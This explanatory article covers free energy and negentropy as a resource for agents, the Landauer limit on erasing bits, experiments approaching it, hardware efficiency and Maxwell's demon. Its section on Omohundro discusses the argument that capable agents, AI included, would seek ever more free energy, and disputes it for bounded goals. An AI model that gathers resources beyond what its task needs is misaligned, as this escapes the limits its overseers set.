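# Free energy and negentropy as a universal currency for achieving goals

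## What are free energy and negentropy, and why call them a universal currency?

Free energy is energy in a form that can still do work, such as the energy in a charged battery or in a hot boiler standing in a cold room. Negentropy, short for negative entropy, is a related quantity that measures how far a physical system is from the most disordered state open to it. Organisms, engines and computers all run on free energy, and since the nineteenth century physicists and biologists have described the competition among living things as a competition for it. Some writers extend this idea to all agents, meaning anything that acts towards a goal, whether a person, an animal or a machine. They argue that if everything an agent does uses free energy, then free energy looks like a currency that serves any purpose, and a capable agent would want as much of it as it could get.

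That line of thought contains two claims that people often confuse. The first, that every goal needs some free energy, is mostly a question for physics. The second, that every goal gives a reason to seek unlimited free energy, depends on what goals are like.

### Energy, work and entropy

The total amount of energy never changes, according to the first law of thermodynamics. When a car burns a litre of petrol on a trip and returns to its parking space, all the energy that was in the fuel still exists as slight warmth in the engine, tyres, road and air. But the driver can't use that energy to make the same trip again.

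Physicists divide transfers of energy into work and heat. Work is energy transferred in an ordered form, as when a motor raises a weight. Heat is energy transferred through the random motion of molecules, and on its own it flows from hotter bodies to colder ones. Work can turn completely into heat, as it does when brakes stop a car. An engine that runs in cycles can turn only part of the heat back into work, and entropy determines the largest fraction it can convert.

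Entropy measures how many microscopic arrangements are compatible with what an observer knows about a system. If someone knows only the temperature and pressure of a litre of air, its molecules could be placed and moving in an enormous number Ω of ways. The entropy is k ln Ω, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. (Kelvins are degrees Celsius counted from absolute zero, so 300 K is 27 °C.) *Temperature as Joules per Bit* (2024) expresses the same quantity in bits by dropping the constant and taking the logarithm to base 2. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely, and it corresponds to k ln 2, or 9.57 × 10⁻²⁴ J/K. Entropy in bits is then roughly the number of such answers the observer still lacks. *Energy, Entropy, Information, and Intelligence* (2012) illustrates this with an expanding gas. Each molecule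 has more places to be in a larger volume, so the observer is missing more information. Doubling the volume at constant temperature adds one bit of missing information per molecule.

An older definition of entropy is easier to use in calculations. A body that takes in a small quantity of heat Q at absolute temperature T gains entropy Q/T. A joule of heat that flows from a hot body to a cold one therefore adds more entropy to the cold body than it removes from the hot one, and nearly everything below depends on this difference.

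The second law of thermodynamics states that the total entropy of everything taking part in a process does not decrease. A process that leaves the total unchanged is thermodynamically reversible. In *The Second Law of Thermodynamics*, a public lecture of 1886, the Austrian physicist Ludwig Boltzmann compared this ideal to a machine whose effort exactly balances its load. Strictly, such a machine does not move. A tiny excess of effort sets it going, and the smaller the excess, the closer the process comes to reversibility and, usually, the longer it takes. Real processes always raise total entropy and so dissipate free energy, permanently losing some work they might have yielded.

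### Two blocks of metal

Suppose two blocks each have a heat capacity of 1,000 J/K, so 1,000 joules of heat warm either one by one degree. One is at 400 K, the other is at 300 K, and insulation isolates the pair from everything else.

If the blocks touch, 50,000 J of heat flows from the hot one to the cold one and both end at 350 K. Their total energy is unchanged, but their total entropy rises. Adding up Q/T as each block's temperature changes gives its entropy change as a logarithm. The hot block loses 1,000 × ln(400/350) = 133.5 J/K of entropy and the cold block gains 1,000 × ln(350/300) = 154.2 J/K, so the pair gains about 20.6 J/K, or 2.2 × 10²⁴ bits.

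Now suppose an ideal engine runs on the heat flowing between the blocks. It leaves total entropy unchanged, so both blocks finish at √(400 × 300) = 346.4 K instead of 350 K. The blocks lose 1,000 × (400 + 300 − 2 × 346.4) ≈ 7,180 J of energy, which the engine converts to work. No engine can produce more without outside help. If the blocks' heat capacity is taken to be the same all the way down to absolute zero, they started with 700,000 J of heat, of which about one per cent was available as work.

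At the start, the pair's entropy was 20.6 J/K below its maximum, and this shortfall is its negentropy. Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, define negentropy in general as the greatest entropy a system could have with its present energy and physical constraints, minus the entropy it has. They call a bounded system a reservoir if an agent controls it and can draw on it until it reaches equilibrium. An agent can also use up a reservoir without extracting any work, by making it absorb entropy from elsewhere. The two blocks can absorb 2.2 × 10²⁴ bits of entropy in this way before they reach a common temperature.

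### How free energy and negentropy are related

Dividing 7,180 J by 20.6 J/K gives about 348 K, which lies between the two possible final temperatures. This suggests that temperature is the exchange rate between work and negentropy, though only approximately here because the blocks change temperature as the engine runs.

A heat bath removes the complication. A bath is any surroundings large enough to absorb heat without changing temperature, such as a big lake. Suppose the 400 K block sits beside a lake at 300 K. As the block cools to 300 K, it releases 100,000 J and its entropy falls by 1,000 × ln(400/300) = 287.7 J/K. The lake must gain at least that much entropy, so at least 300 × 287.7 ≈ 86,300 J must enter it as waste heat, the low-temperature heat that every user of free energy has to give off. The other 13,700 J can leave as work. If someone drops the block into the lake instead, they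 get no work, and the lake absorbs the full 100,000 J and gains 333.3 J/K. Total entropy then rises by 45.65 J/K. Multiplying that by 300 K gives the 13,700 J that could have been work.

The general proof takes only a few lines. Define the free energy of a system as

F = U − TS

where U is its energy, S its entropy and T the temperature of the bath. Let the system come to equilibrium with the bath at constant volume, and let its energy fall by u and its entropy by s on the way. The second law requires the bath to receive at least Ts of heat, so the work can be at most u − Ts, which is exactly the fall in F. If nobody extracts any work, all of u flows into the bath, and total entropy rises by u/T − s, which is the fall in F divided by T. Therefore

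maximum work = fall in free energy = T × negentropy of system and bath together.

At a fixed temperature, free energy and negentropy measure the same resource in different units, joules and bits. One bit corresponds to kT ln 2 of work, which is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ J at 300 K and a hundredth of that at 3 K. Engineers often prefer a third name, exergy, which *Maximum power in evolution, ecology and economics* (Hall and McWhirter, 2023) defines as the work a system can do as it comes to equilibrium with its environment.

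By that definition, free energy is a property of a system together with its surroundings, although the symbol F doesn't show this. The 400 K block has none in an oven at 400 K, even though it holds as many joules there as it did beside the lake. A block of ice in a warm room has some, because heat flowing into the ice can drive an engine, just as heat flowing out of a boiler can.

Neuroscientists also use "free energy" to mean variational free energy, a statistical quantity in Karl Friston's theory of the brain that sets an upper bound on how surprising an organism's sensory input is (Fields, Goldstein and Sandved-Smith, 2024, *Making the Thermodynamic Cost of Active Inference Explicit*). *Information and Efficiency in the Nervous System* (Sengupta, Stemmler and Friston, 2013) states that this is not thermodynamic free energy, because it describes a probability distribution over the states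 of the world that a brain represents, whereas thermodynamic free energy describes the physical state of the brain itself.

### The Earth's income

The Earth illustrates the difference between energy and free energy on a large scale. It absorbs about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight, a figure that *Evolution and the second law of thermodynamics* (2009) takes from the physicist Daniel Styer, and radiates almost exactly as much back to space. If it didn't, it would heat up or cool down until it did. The Earth's net energy gain over a year is therefore close to zero.

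Sunlight leaves the Sun at 5,772 K, and the Earth radiates the energy back to space at an effective 255 K. *Dark Energy, Anthropic Selection Effects, Entropy and Life* (2010) estimates that about 20 infrared photons leave the Earth for each solar photon that arrives. The same energy spread over 20 times as many photons has far more entropy. The simplest estimate of the entropy produced is P/T for the Earth minus P/T for the Sun, where P is the absorbed power. These temperatures give about 4.5 × 10¹⁴ J/K per second. *Order out of Randomness* (2017) gets 9 × 10¹⁴ from the same temperatures, so the figure is accurate to within a factor of about two.

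Winds, rivers, forests and almost all human industry draw on this flow, but they capture only part of it. *How to sustain the terrestrial biosphere in the Anthropocene?* (2022) lists three ways of getting free energy from sunlight on a planetary scale: heat engines such as the circulation of the atmosphere, photosynthesis, and solar panels. Where sunlight only warms bare rock and the rock radiates the heat away, the free energy disappears without doing any work.

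### From Boltzmann to Omohundro

In his 1886 lecture, Boltzmann argued that organisms compete for entropy, which becomes available as energy passes from the hot Sun to the cold Earth. Plants spread their leaves to catch this energy as it passes. He said organisms do not compete for raw materials, because air, water and soil are plentiful, or for energy itself, because every object around them is full of heat, though they cannot convert it. Since organisms need to get rid of entropy, Boltzmann plainly meant "low entropy", and Hall and McWhirter insert the word "low" when they quote the passage.

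Alfred Lotka, an American mathematician and chemist, turned the remark into a principle of evolution. In *Contribution to the Energetics of Evolution*, Lotka (1922) credited Boltzmann with the insight that living things compete for "available energy", and added that the advantage goes to organisms that capture it most efficiently and direct it towards the survival of their species. *What did Lotka really say?*, a later reassessment, confirms that he meant exergy rather than energy as such. Lotka concluded that natural selection tends to maximise the flow of available energy through the living world. Luís Bettencourt, in an introduction to *Maximum Power as a Physical Principle of Evolution*, writes that the idea must be true because it follows from the laws of physics. That seems too strong. Physics establishes that an organism needs available energy, but the advantage of capturing more than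 its rivals comes from competition. Lotka also limited the tendency to conditions where matter and available energy remain unused. According to Hall and McWhirter, he thought the most economical organisms have the advantage where the supply is limited.

The physicist Erwin Schrödinger (1944) made the phrase "negative entropy" famous in *What is Life?* He mocked restaurant menus that printed the energy content of each dish, arguing that an adult's energy content stays constant and one calorie is as good as another, so merely exchanging calories could achieve nothing. "What an organism feeds upon is negative entropy," he wrote. After physicists objected, he added a note saying that he would have discussed free energy if he had been writing for colleagues, but that lay readers would have taken the word "free" as decoration. Franz Simon, a low-temperature physicist, had also pointed out that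 people cannot live on charcoal or diamond, although either one, together with the oxygen to burn it, is a highly ordered state of matter. Schrödinger conceded that printing energy content on menus made sense, because the body disposes of surplus entropy by shedding heat and has to replace that heat.

The physicist Léon Brillouin shortened "negative entropy" to "negentropy" and applied the idea to information. In *The Negentropy Principle of Information* (1953), he treated information about a system as a negative term in its entropy, and argued that any experiment that yields information must also increase entropy by at least as much as the information gained.

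The comparison with money came from the study of energy in history. Vaclav Smil, a scholar of energy and its uses, wrote that "energy is the only universal currency". Fred Spier quotes the fuller version from Smil's *Energies* (1999), which says that one form of energy must turn into another for stars to shine, plants to grow and civilisations to evolve. Strictly, these examples require free energy rather than just energy, for the reason Boltzmann gave: the heat in a lake is energy, but it can't do work by itself.

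The computer scientist Steve Omohundro brought free energy into the discussion of artificial intelligence. In a March 2008 conference talk, published in transcript as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he listed the basic resources as space, time, free energy and matter, and argued that more of them would help with almost any goal. Reilly and Lloyd (2025), in *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers*, likewise list time, energy, entropy and free energy as physical resources for computation. Both lists include free energy as one resource among several, so calling it *the* universal currency goes further than either list does.

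### The argument in four steps

The full argument, which nobody in this history sets out in one place, goes as follows.

1. An agent pursues any goal by changing some physical state or by holding one fixed.
2. Doing either uses up negentropy.
3. Negentropy from any source can pay for any such use, so it works as a currency.
4. An agent therefore gains from getting more of it.

Step 1 seems plausible for goals about the physical world, and even proving a theorem requires marks on paper or activity in a brain. Step 2 requires more than the second law, which forbids total entropy from falling but does not require it to rise. If the ideal engine between the two blocks uses its 7,180 J to lift a weight, no free energy is lost. It is now in the weight, and lowering the weight would restore the blocks to 400 K and 300 K. Free energy is lost only where a process is less than ideal, or where the task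 itself unavoidably uses some up, as erasing computer memory does according to a limit that the physicist Rolf Landauer derived. How much of what agents do falls into either category needs a separate argument.

For step 3, there is good evidence that very different sources are interchangeable. Boltzmann described a container with nitrogen in the lower half and hydrogen in the upper half, both at the same temperature and pressure. Lord Rayleigh had shown that a device that lets such gases mix indirectly can turn part of their heat into work, even without a temperature difference. Bennett and colleagues state that one bit of negentropy removes one bit of error from a computer's memory, whatever the temperature of the surroundings. They add that a civilisation that wanted only to arrange matter into galaxy-sized works of art would use the same supply of negentropy to make up for its losses to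 friction.

Still, negentropy differs from money in two ways. Whoever receives a coin can spend it again, but once a process dissipates negentropy, no one can use it. A supply of negentropy is also useful only to an agent that can convert it. In Simon's charcoal example, a furnace can use the charcoal but a stomach cannot.

Step 4 differs from the earlier steps because the laws of thermodynamics don't cover gain. Omohundro supplies the missing premise in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), writing that better outcomes "can usually be achieved as more resources become available". Whether that holds depends on the goal. An agent that wants to win as many games of chess as possible can always use more free energy, but one that wants to win a single game this afternoon needs only a finite amount, and physics alone gives it no reason to want more.

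## What does it cost to erase one bit of information?

Erasing a bit means resetting a memory to a standard state, such as 0, whatever it held before. Landauer argued in 1961 that erasing a random bit releases at least kT ln 2 of heat into surroundings at temperature T. This Landauer limit is 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ J at 300 K, which equals the work that one bit of negentropy can yield. One joule, about the work needed to lift an apple by a metre, could therefore erase at most about 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits. Better engineering cannot lower the limit, which is why it matters to the claim that agents unavoidably use up negentropy.

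### Deriving the limit

A memory that holds one random bit has two possible states, and so an entropy of k ln 2. After the reset only one state is possible, and the entropy is zero. By the second law, the surroundings must gain at least the k ln 2 that the memory has lost. A heat bath gains Q/T when it takes in heat Q, and therefore

Q/T ≥ k ln 2, or Q ≥ kT ln 2.

If a 0 and a 1 have the same energy, resetting the memory doesn't change its energy, so the heat released must come from the work done to reset it.

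A single molecule in a box can store one bit. A partition divides the box in half, and the molecule represents 0 when it is on the left and 1 when it is on the right. To reset this memory to 0 without checking which half the molecule is in, someone can remove the partition, let the molecule move through the whole box, and then slowly push in a piston from the right until only the left half remains. The molecule keeps hitting the piston and exerts an average pressure of kT/V, where V is the volume. Halving the volume against that pressure takes kT ln 2 of work, which the molecule passes to the walls as heat.

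The minimum heat released depends on how uncertain the bit is. A memory that holds a 1 nine times out of ten has an entropy of 0.47 bits, so the minimum is 47% of what it would be if 0 and 1 were equally likely. If the machine resetting the bit already has a record of its value, the minimum is zero, because the machine can leave a 0 alone and turn a 1 into a 0 by steps that are reversible in principle.

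Landauer's principle also doesn't require every operation on information to dissipate energy. Holding a bit in memory doesn't change the memory's entropy. Copying a random bit onto a blank memory produces two memories that always agree, so the pair has two possible states, just as it had before the copy, and the second law doesn't require any heat. A measurement is a copy of this kind, from the thing measured to a blank instrument. Brillouin had argued that acquiring information must dissipate energy, but Chattopadhyay, Misra and colleagues (2025), in *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation*, credit Charles Bennett with showing in 1982 that measurement and storage can in principle avoid this and that only erasure must dissipate energy. *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* (2019) describes an experiment that supports the distinction. The experimenters dissipated much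 less than kT ln 2 when they moved charge across a resistor without erasing known information.

Erasing a bit at the limit gives off heat, but the free energy used can sometimes be recovered. If the bit was random, a slow erasure moves k ln 2 of entropy from the memory to the bath and leaves the total unchanged. As the blank memory becomes random again, it can turn kT ln 2 of heat back into work. But computers mostly erase intermediate results, which they calculated from data they still hold. Given those data, such a bit has no entropy. Resetting it without using those data still adds k ln 2 to the bath but removes no entropy from the memory as a whole, so the free energy is permanently lost.

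### Does the proof assume its conclusion?

Much of the fame of Landauer's principle comes from Maxwell's demon, an imaginary being that sorts molecules and seems to get work out of a single heat bath. The usual defence of the second law is that the demon must eventually erase its memory, which takes at least as much work as the sorting yields.

The philosophers John Earman and John Norton objected to this defence in the second part of *Exorcist XIV* (1999). They argued that if the demon is an ordinary thermodynamic system, the second law covers it by assumption, and nobody needs a principle about information to conclude that the demon fails. If it isn't, defenders have to justify Landauer's principle on independent grounds, and Earman and Norton found that nobody had done so. The derivation above assumes the second law, so it would be circular as a defence of that law.

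In *Eaters of the Lotus* (2005), Norton also disputed the derivation's first step. When a memory holds data, the partition keeps the molecule on one definite side of the box. Norton denied that not knowing which side gives the memory the thermodynamic entropy of a molecule free to move through the whole box. He argued that people get k ln 2 by grouping many memories with different contents and treating the collection as a gas in equilibrium. In the box example, the loss comes from removing the partition, which lets the molecule spread into empty space without doing work. Norton asked why every possible method of erasure must include such a step.

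James Ladyman, Stuart Presnell, Tony Short and Berry Groisman replied in *The Connection between Logical and Thermodynamic Irreversibility* (2007). They started from Lord Kelvin's version of the second law, under which no process can turn heat from a single bath into work and change nothing else. Then they supposed that a device could reset a random bit using less than kT ln 2 of work. The device could record which half of a box a molecule was in, the molecule could deliver kT ln 2 of work by pushing a piston, and the device could then reset itself using less work than that. The only net change would be that some heat had become work, which the second law forbids, so no such device can exist.

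This argument answers the 2005 objection fairly well, because it rules out every method of erasure that dissipates less heat than the principle requires, without first assigning an entropy to stored data. It assumes that the second law holds on average over many runs and that the measurement and the expansion run without loss. Norton later argued that thermal fluctuations prevent such lossless operation. *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* therefore goes too far in treating the matter as closed by statistical physics. But the circularity is a problem only for people who want to use the principle to defend the second law. Anyone who already accepts the second law can use the principle to work out how much free energy an agent must use.

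### Experimental tests

Nobody tested the principle for about fifty years, mainly because the heat is far too small for a thermometer to measure. Tests became possible when physicists learned to calculate the heat from the path of a single particle and the forces acting on it (Jun, Gavrilov and Bechhoefer, 2014, *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap*).

Antoine Bérut and colleagues published the first test in 2012. They used a silica bead two micrometres across, according to *Irreversible entropy production, from quantum to classical* (2020). A laser switched its focus rapidly between two points, so the bead behaved as if it sat in one of two wells with a high barrier between them. *A friendly guide to exorcising Maxwell's demon* (2025) explains that moving the chamber around the bead tilted the wells. To erase the bit, they lowered the barrier, tilted the wells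 until the bead ended on the right, whichever side it had started on, and raised the barrier again. Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto report in a fuller account, *Information and thermodynamics* (2015), that the average heat levelled off at kT ln 2 as they made the cycles longer.

Jun and colleagues describe that experiment as a test of partial erasure, and they built a different trap for their own. It tracked a particle in a liquid and used electricity to apply the force that an imaginary pair of wells would have exerted at its position, so they could choose the shape of the wells freely. The average work again approached kT ln 2 when they erased the bit slowly. In control runs, they moved the particle in similar ways without halving the number of states it could be in, which could be done with almost no work.

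In 2016 Jeongmin Hong, Jeffrey Bokor and colleagues at Berkeley reset bits in nanomagnets, a technology that computers might use. Each magnet stores a bit in its direction of magnetisation. The team used one magnetic field to weaken the barrier between the two directions and another to tip the magnet. Campus Technology's *Berkeley Researchers Demonstrate Ultra Low Energy Magnetic Chips* (2016) reports that these magnetic bits could reach the Landauer limit.

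Such experiments show that people can get very close to the limit. They can't show that no method uses less energy than the limit, which was Norton's question, so that claim still depends on the second law.

Ordinary computer memory behaves differently. In *Thermodynamic Constraints in Dynamic Random-Access Memory Cells*, Shimizu, Chida and colleagues (2025) tested DRAM, the main type of working memory, which stores each bit as charge on a capacitor behind a transistor. They counted single electrons moving on and off the capacitor and calculated the heat from those movements. They ran the erasure 1,998 times at each setting, slowly enough that speed could not explain any extra heat. The heat always exceeded the limit, and the excess grew as they reduced the error rate.

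The paper attributes this to the shape of the energy curve. Unlike the bead, which could rest in either of two wells, a capacitor has only one energy minimum, at neutral charge. A stored 0 or 1 has more energy than that minimum, and only the switched-off transistor keeps the capacitor from returning to neutral. Erasure starts by turning the transistor on, which releases the stored energy as heat, however slowly the remaining steps are done. When the two values lie 3.7 electrons either side of the midpoint, the paper's formula gives about 4.3 kT of heat, or six times the Landauer limit. The wasted heat grows with the square of that distance, so a memory that rarely makes errors, which needs its values farther apart, wastes much more.

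### A bit at five times the limit, and its refrigerator

A memory with two true wells can do better. *Approaching Landauer's limit in a single superconducting vortex memory bit* (Fridman, Keren and colleagues, 2026) describes a bit stored in the position of a vortex, a whirl of current that carries one quantum of magnetic flux through a superconductor. Irregularities in the superconductor, a niobium film 55 nanometres thick and cooled to 4.2 K, gave the vortex two resting places a few nanometres apart. An alternating current pushed the vortex back and forth while a magnetic sensor on the tip of a needle tracked it.

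In the best case, a full cycle took about four times the Landauer limit. A full cycle differs from an erasure because the vortex crosses the barrier twice and always starts on a known side, whereas half of all random bits are already where a reset would put them. The continuous drive didn't allow a real erasure, so Fridman and colleagues simulated one. The widely reported figure of five times the limit comes from that simulation, at 150,000 operations a second. At 250 million a second, about as fast as they think the vortex could go, they expect roughly ten times the limit.

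Five times the limit at 4.2 K is only 2 × 10⁻²² J, less than a tenth of the limit at room temperature. But a refrigerator has to pump that heat up to room temperature, and even an ideal one needs 300/4.2 − 1, or about 70, joules of work for each joule it removes. Adding that work brings the total to 1.4 × 10⁻²⁰ J per erasure, which is exactly five times the limit at 300 K. So even with an ideal refrigerator, the cold memory uses as much energy per erasure as a room-temperature memory that also runs at five times its limit.

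Real refrigerators are much less efficient. MIT's *Zeptojoule Computing* (2026), the abstract of a thesis defence, puts the overhead at about 1,000 watts for each watt of heat removed at 4 K. At that rate, each erasure takes 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ J, about 70 times the room-temperature limit. Amir (2026), in *'Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics'*, also points out that refrigeration considerably reduces the bit's claimed million-fold advantage over today's chips.

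### Why speed costs extra

The Landauer limit is the minimum work for an erasure with no time limit. A faster erasure takes extra work, which for a bead in water goes into overcoming drag. Drag is proportional to speed, so if γ is the drag coefficient, moving the bead a distance d in a time τ takes a force of about γd/τ and therefore about γd²/τ of work. Halving the time doubles this extra work. Albert Einstein showed that a particle's diffusion constant D equals kT/γ, so the extra work is also about kT times (d²/D)/τ, where d²/D is roughly the time the bead would take to diffuse that far.

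A rigorous treatment gives a bound of the same form:

average work ≥ kT (ln 2 + B/τ).

Barros, Whitelam and colleagues (2026), in *Work as a function of protocol duration for the efficient erasure*, explain that B is comparable to this diffusion time and that the bound holds when the memory finishes in equilibrium. Letting the memory finish out of equilibrium can cut B by up to a factor of four in very fast erasures.

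That bound was derived for memories like the bead, in which friction stops all motion at once. Barros and colleagues studied a memory that keeps swinging, a microscopic cantilever vibrating in air at 1,090 hertz. An electrode and a fast feedback loop gave it two wells, and friction took about two periods to settle it. For slow erasures the extra work again shrank in proportion to 1/τ, and in their simulations B was 4.2 periods, or about four milliseconds. An erasure that lasts 40 milliseconds therefore takes about 0.1 kT more work than the limit of 0.69 kT.

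When an erasure is shorter than the settling time, heat has no time to leave the cantilever, so squeezing its motion into half its range doubles its temperature. Its average energy also doubles from its starting value of kT, so the squeeze takes kT of work instead of 0.69 kT, plus an extra amount that increases as the erasure gets shorter. At these speeds, a simple schedule often left the cantilever in the wrong well. Barros and colleagues trained a neural network on a simulation to find better schedules, then tested them on the real device. The new schedules failed 0.1% to 1% of the time at speeds where the simple schedule failed completely, and they needed much less work.

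A good schedule can also save energy in systems far larger than one bit. Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying and minimizing dissipation in a non-equilibrium phase transition*, applied a rising voltage to a thin layer of liquid crystal, the kind of material used in flat displays. Its molecules start to tilt at 6.1 volts. Close to that threshold they respond very slowly, so they lag behind a steadily rising voltage, and some of the work turns into heat. The team had a computer alter the schedule at random, measured the heat after each change, and mostly kept the changes that reduced it. The best schedules raised the voltage quickly, slowed almost to a stop near the threshold, and then raised it quickly again. They produced a third as much heat as a steady rise.

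The paper appeared in *Physical Review Letters* in August 2026. In *To make computers more energy efficient, SLAC researchers follow the heat*, a statement for the SLAC National Accelerator Laboratory, where part of the team works, Ayshford (2026) gives the saving as more than 60 per cent and notes that liquid crystals aren't computing devices. The smallest energy the team could resolve, about 10⁻¹¹ J, is more than three billion times the Landauer limit. Their result is about the energy wasted by running a process quickly, which designers can reduce without getting anywhere near the limit.

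### How far present hardware is from the limit

*Zeptojoule Computing* estimates that silicon transistors use 10,000 times the minimum energy, while Chattopadhyay and colleagues estimate that modern computers use a billion times the minimum. The two figures probably measure different things, since a single arithmetic operation involves thousands of transistors and moving data also takes a good deal of energy.

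Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in September 2026 that the computing equipment in Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre then operating, could draw 946 megawatts. At the Landauer limit for 300 K, that much power would be enough to erase about 3.3 × 10²⁹ bits a second.

One of Nvidia's GB200 racks, a common choice for AI, draws roughly 130 kilowatts and can perform about 1.8 × 10¹⁷ sixteen-bit arithmetic operations a second at its peak. With 946 megawatts, an operator could run about 7,000 of these racks, for about 1.3 × 10²¹ operations a second. Each operation would then use as much energy as erasing 250 million bits at the limit. But a chip discards many bits per operation. If it discards a few thousand, which is only a guess from the number of logic gates in a multiplier, it uses closer to 100,000 times the limit for each bit.

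Much of that gap arises because most circuits, like the DRAM cell, hold a bit as charge and throw away the stored energy when the bit changes. Shimizu and colleagues expect the same constraint to apply across much of modern electronics. Removing it would require different circuits, not just slower clocks. *Zeptojoule Computing* describes one such alternative, superconducting logic that uses about 10⁻²¹ J per operation at five billion operations a second. Cooling multiplies that energy by a thousand, to 10⁻¹⁸ J. This is still about 350 times the room-temperature limit, but roughly a thirtieth of what the same abstract implies for a silicon transistor.

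## Can information be used as fuel?

A blank memory can act as fuel, because randomizing each bit can turn up to kT ln 2 of heat into work. Knowing something about a physical system also makes it possible to extract a definite amount of work from it. Physicists reached this conclusion through a puzzle about the second law of thermodynamics. Since 2010, experimenters have built tiny engines that run on information, though the energies involved are minute.

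### Maxwell's demon and Szilard's engine

In an 1867 letter, the Scottish physicist James Clerk Maxwell proposed "picking a hole" in the second law. He imagined gas at a single temperature filling two chambers joined by a small door. Some of the molecules move faster than others, and a being at the door lets only fast ones into one chamber and only slow ones into the other. One chamber warms up, the other cools down, and an engine could run on the temperature difference, although nobody has done any work on the gas. Lord Kelvin later called the being a demon.

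A door alone can't sort the molecules. A door light enough to respond to single molecules would also shake with heat and let molecules through both ways, an explanation that *A friendly guide to exorcising Maxwell's demon* credits to the physicist Marian Smoluchowski. This left open whether a being or a computer could sort them by observing them and acting on what it found.

In 1929 the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard reduced the problem to a single molecule in a box, in contact with a heat bath at temperature T. One cycle of his engine goes as follows.

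1. The operator slides a thin partition into the middle of the box, which ideally takes no work. The molecule is now in one half, but the operator doesn't know which.
2. The operator finds out which half it is in and records the answer, 0 or 1, in a blank memory.
3. The operator attaches a weight to the partition, so that the weight rises as the partition moves away from the molecule. The molecule slowly pushes the partition to the far end. It does kT ln 2 of work, the same amount that compressing it into half the box would take, and draws that much heat from the bath.
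4. The operator removes the partition, and the box is as it was at the start.

The cycle does not violate Kelvin's version of the second law, because it also changes the memory, which was blank and now holds a random bit. The operator needs another blank bit for the next cycle.

### Why the second law survives

Szilard thought finding the molecule must produce at least as much entropy as the engine removes. In the 1950s Brillouin and Dennis Gabor tried to explain why. A box at a uniform temperature is full of thermal radiation, which doesn't reveal where the molecule is. The demon therefore needs a lamp whose photons stand out from that background, and using the lamp dissipates energy of the order of kT. This argument covers only measurements made with light. *A friendly guide* also argues that it is circular, because it relies on a law of thermal radiation that physicists derive from the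 second law.

Bennett answered that the measurement need not dissipate energy, but resetting the memory for the next cycle uses up the gain. The physicist Benjamin Schumacher turned this into a version of the second law, which *Temperature as Joules per Bit* quotes: "No physical process has as its sole result the erasure of information."

In *Minimal Energy Cost of Thermodynamic Information Processing*, Sagawa and Ueda (2008) showed that either answer can be right, depending on how the memory works. Their example is a memory that is itself a molecule in a box, which a partition divides unequally. The left side has four-fifths of the volume and stands for 0, and the right side has one-fifth and stands for 1. A blank memory holds a 0, so recording a 0 takes no work. Recording a 1 means squeezing the memory's molecule into a quarter of its former volume, which takes kT ln 4 of work. Half of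 all measurements give a 1, so a measurement takes kT ln 2 on average.

Erasing this memory then takes no net work. Sliding its partition to the middle yields 0.22 kT on average, since the molecule is equally likely to be on the small side, where it expands, or the large side, where it is compressed. The operator then removes the partition and uses 0.22 kT to push the molecule back into the left four-fifths. In a memory with equal halves, measurement takes no work and erasure takes kT ln 2, as Bennett held. Only the total work of measurement and erasure has a minimum, which is kT ln 2 for a perfect one-bit measurement.

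Whether a measurement requires work also depends on which steps are counted as part of it. According to *The Minimal Work Cost of Information Processing* (2012), a measurement that otherwise requires no work does require some if it includes preparing the blank memory.

### A machine that runs on blank tape

In *Work and information processing in a solvable model of Maxwell's demon*, Mandal and Jarzynski (2012) acknowledged doubts like Norton's about giving random data a thermodynamic meaning, and observed that the debate lacked a concrete device. They designed one on paper that needs no intelligent operator and calculated how it would behave.

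The device has a pointer with three positions, A, B and C, and heat knocks it at random from one to the next. A tape of bits passes by at constant speed, and the pointer interacts with one bit at a time. The pointer can complete a turn, from C to A, only if the current bit flips from 0 to 1 at the same moment, and it can go back from A to C only if the bit flips from 1 to 0. Each forward turn raises a weight slightly, using heat from the bath, and each backward turn lowers it.

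Suppose the tape arrives blank, with every bit a 0. While a bit is in place, the pointer may complete a turn and undo it several times. But if the bit moves on as a 1, the turn is permanent, because going back would require a 1 and the next bit is a 0. So over many bits the pointer can only advance, and the weight rises. The tape leaves as a random mixture of 0s and 1s.

Mandal and Jarzynski proved that the average work per bit, W, obeys

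W ≤ kT ΔS,

where ΔS is the increase in the tape's entropy per bit, measured in nats. (A nat is the unit that results from using natural logarithms, and one bit is ln 2, or 0.69 nats.) A blank bit that becomes completely random could thus yield at most kT ln 2. This particular machine yields less. Its equations give a maximum of about 0.28 kT per blank bit, 40% of the limit, when each lift takes about 1.3 kT and the tape moves very slowly. The machine reaches the bound only as the weight comes close to balancing the tape's tendency to become random, and then it almost stops.

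A completely random tape can't lift anything. If the weight is heavy enough, the machine runs in reverse, so the weight falls and the tape leaves with more 0s than it had. The inequality then becomes Landauer's limit. The same device can therefore use up blank tape to raise a weight, or make blank tape by lowering one. *An autonomous and reversible Maxwell's demon* (Barato and Seifert, 2013) describes a simpler version whose tape can move in either direction, so it can also be in true equilibrium.

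A tape with a pattern on it can also serve as fuel. Mandal and Jarzynski considered one on which every bit appears twice, such as 0011110011. Even if it has as many 1s as 0s, a machine that reads the bits in pairs can lift a weight by breaking up the repetition. The machine uses up order, and a blank tape has the simplest kind. Boltzmann's container of unmixed nitrogen and hydrogen holds the same kind of fuel. Letting the gases mix reversibly yields kT ln 2 of work per molecule, the same as one blank bit.

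### How much work a measurement can yield

Real measurements are imperfect, and an unreliable answer is worth less than a reliable one. In *Second Law of Thermodynamics with Discrete Quantum Feedback Control*, Sagawa and Ueda (2007) worked out how much less. For a system in contact with one heat bath,

extractable work ≤ fall in free energy + kT × I.

Here I is the mutual information in nats, which is how much the measurement reduces uncertainty about the system. If the measurement reveals nothing, I is zero and the formula reduces to the ordinary second law. For Szilard's engine with a perfect measurement, I is ln 2 and the engine reaches the bound.

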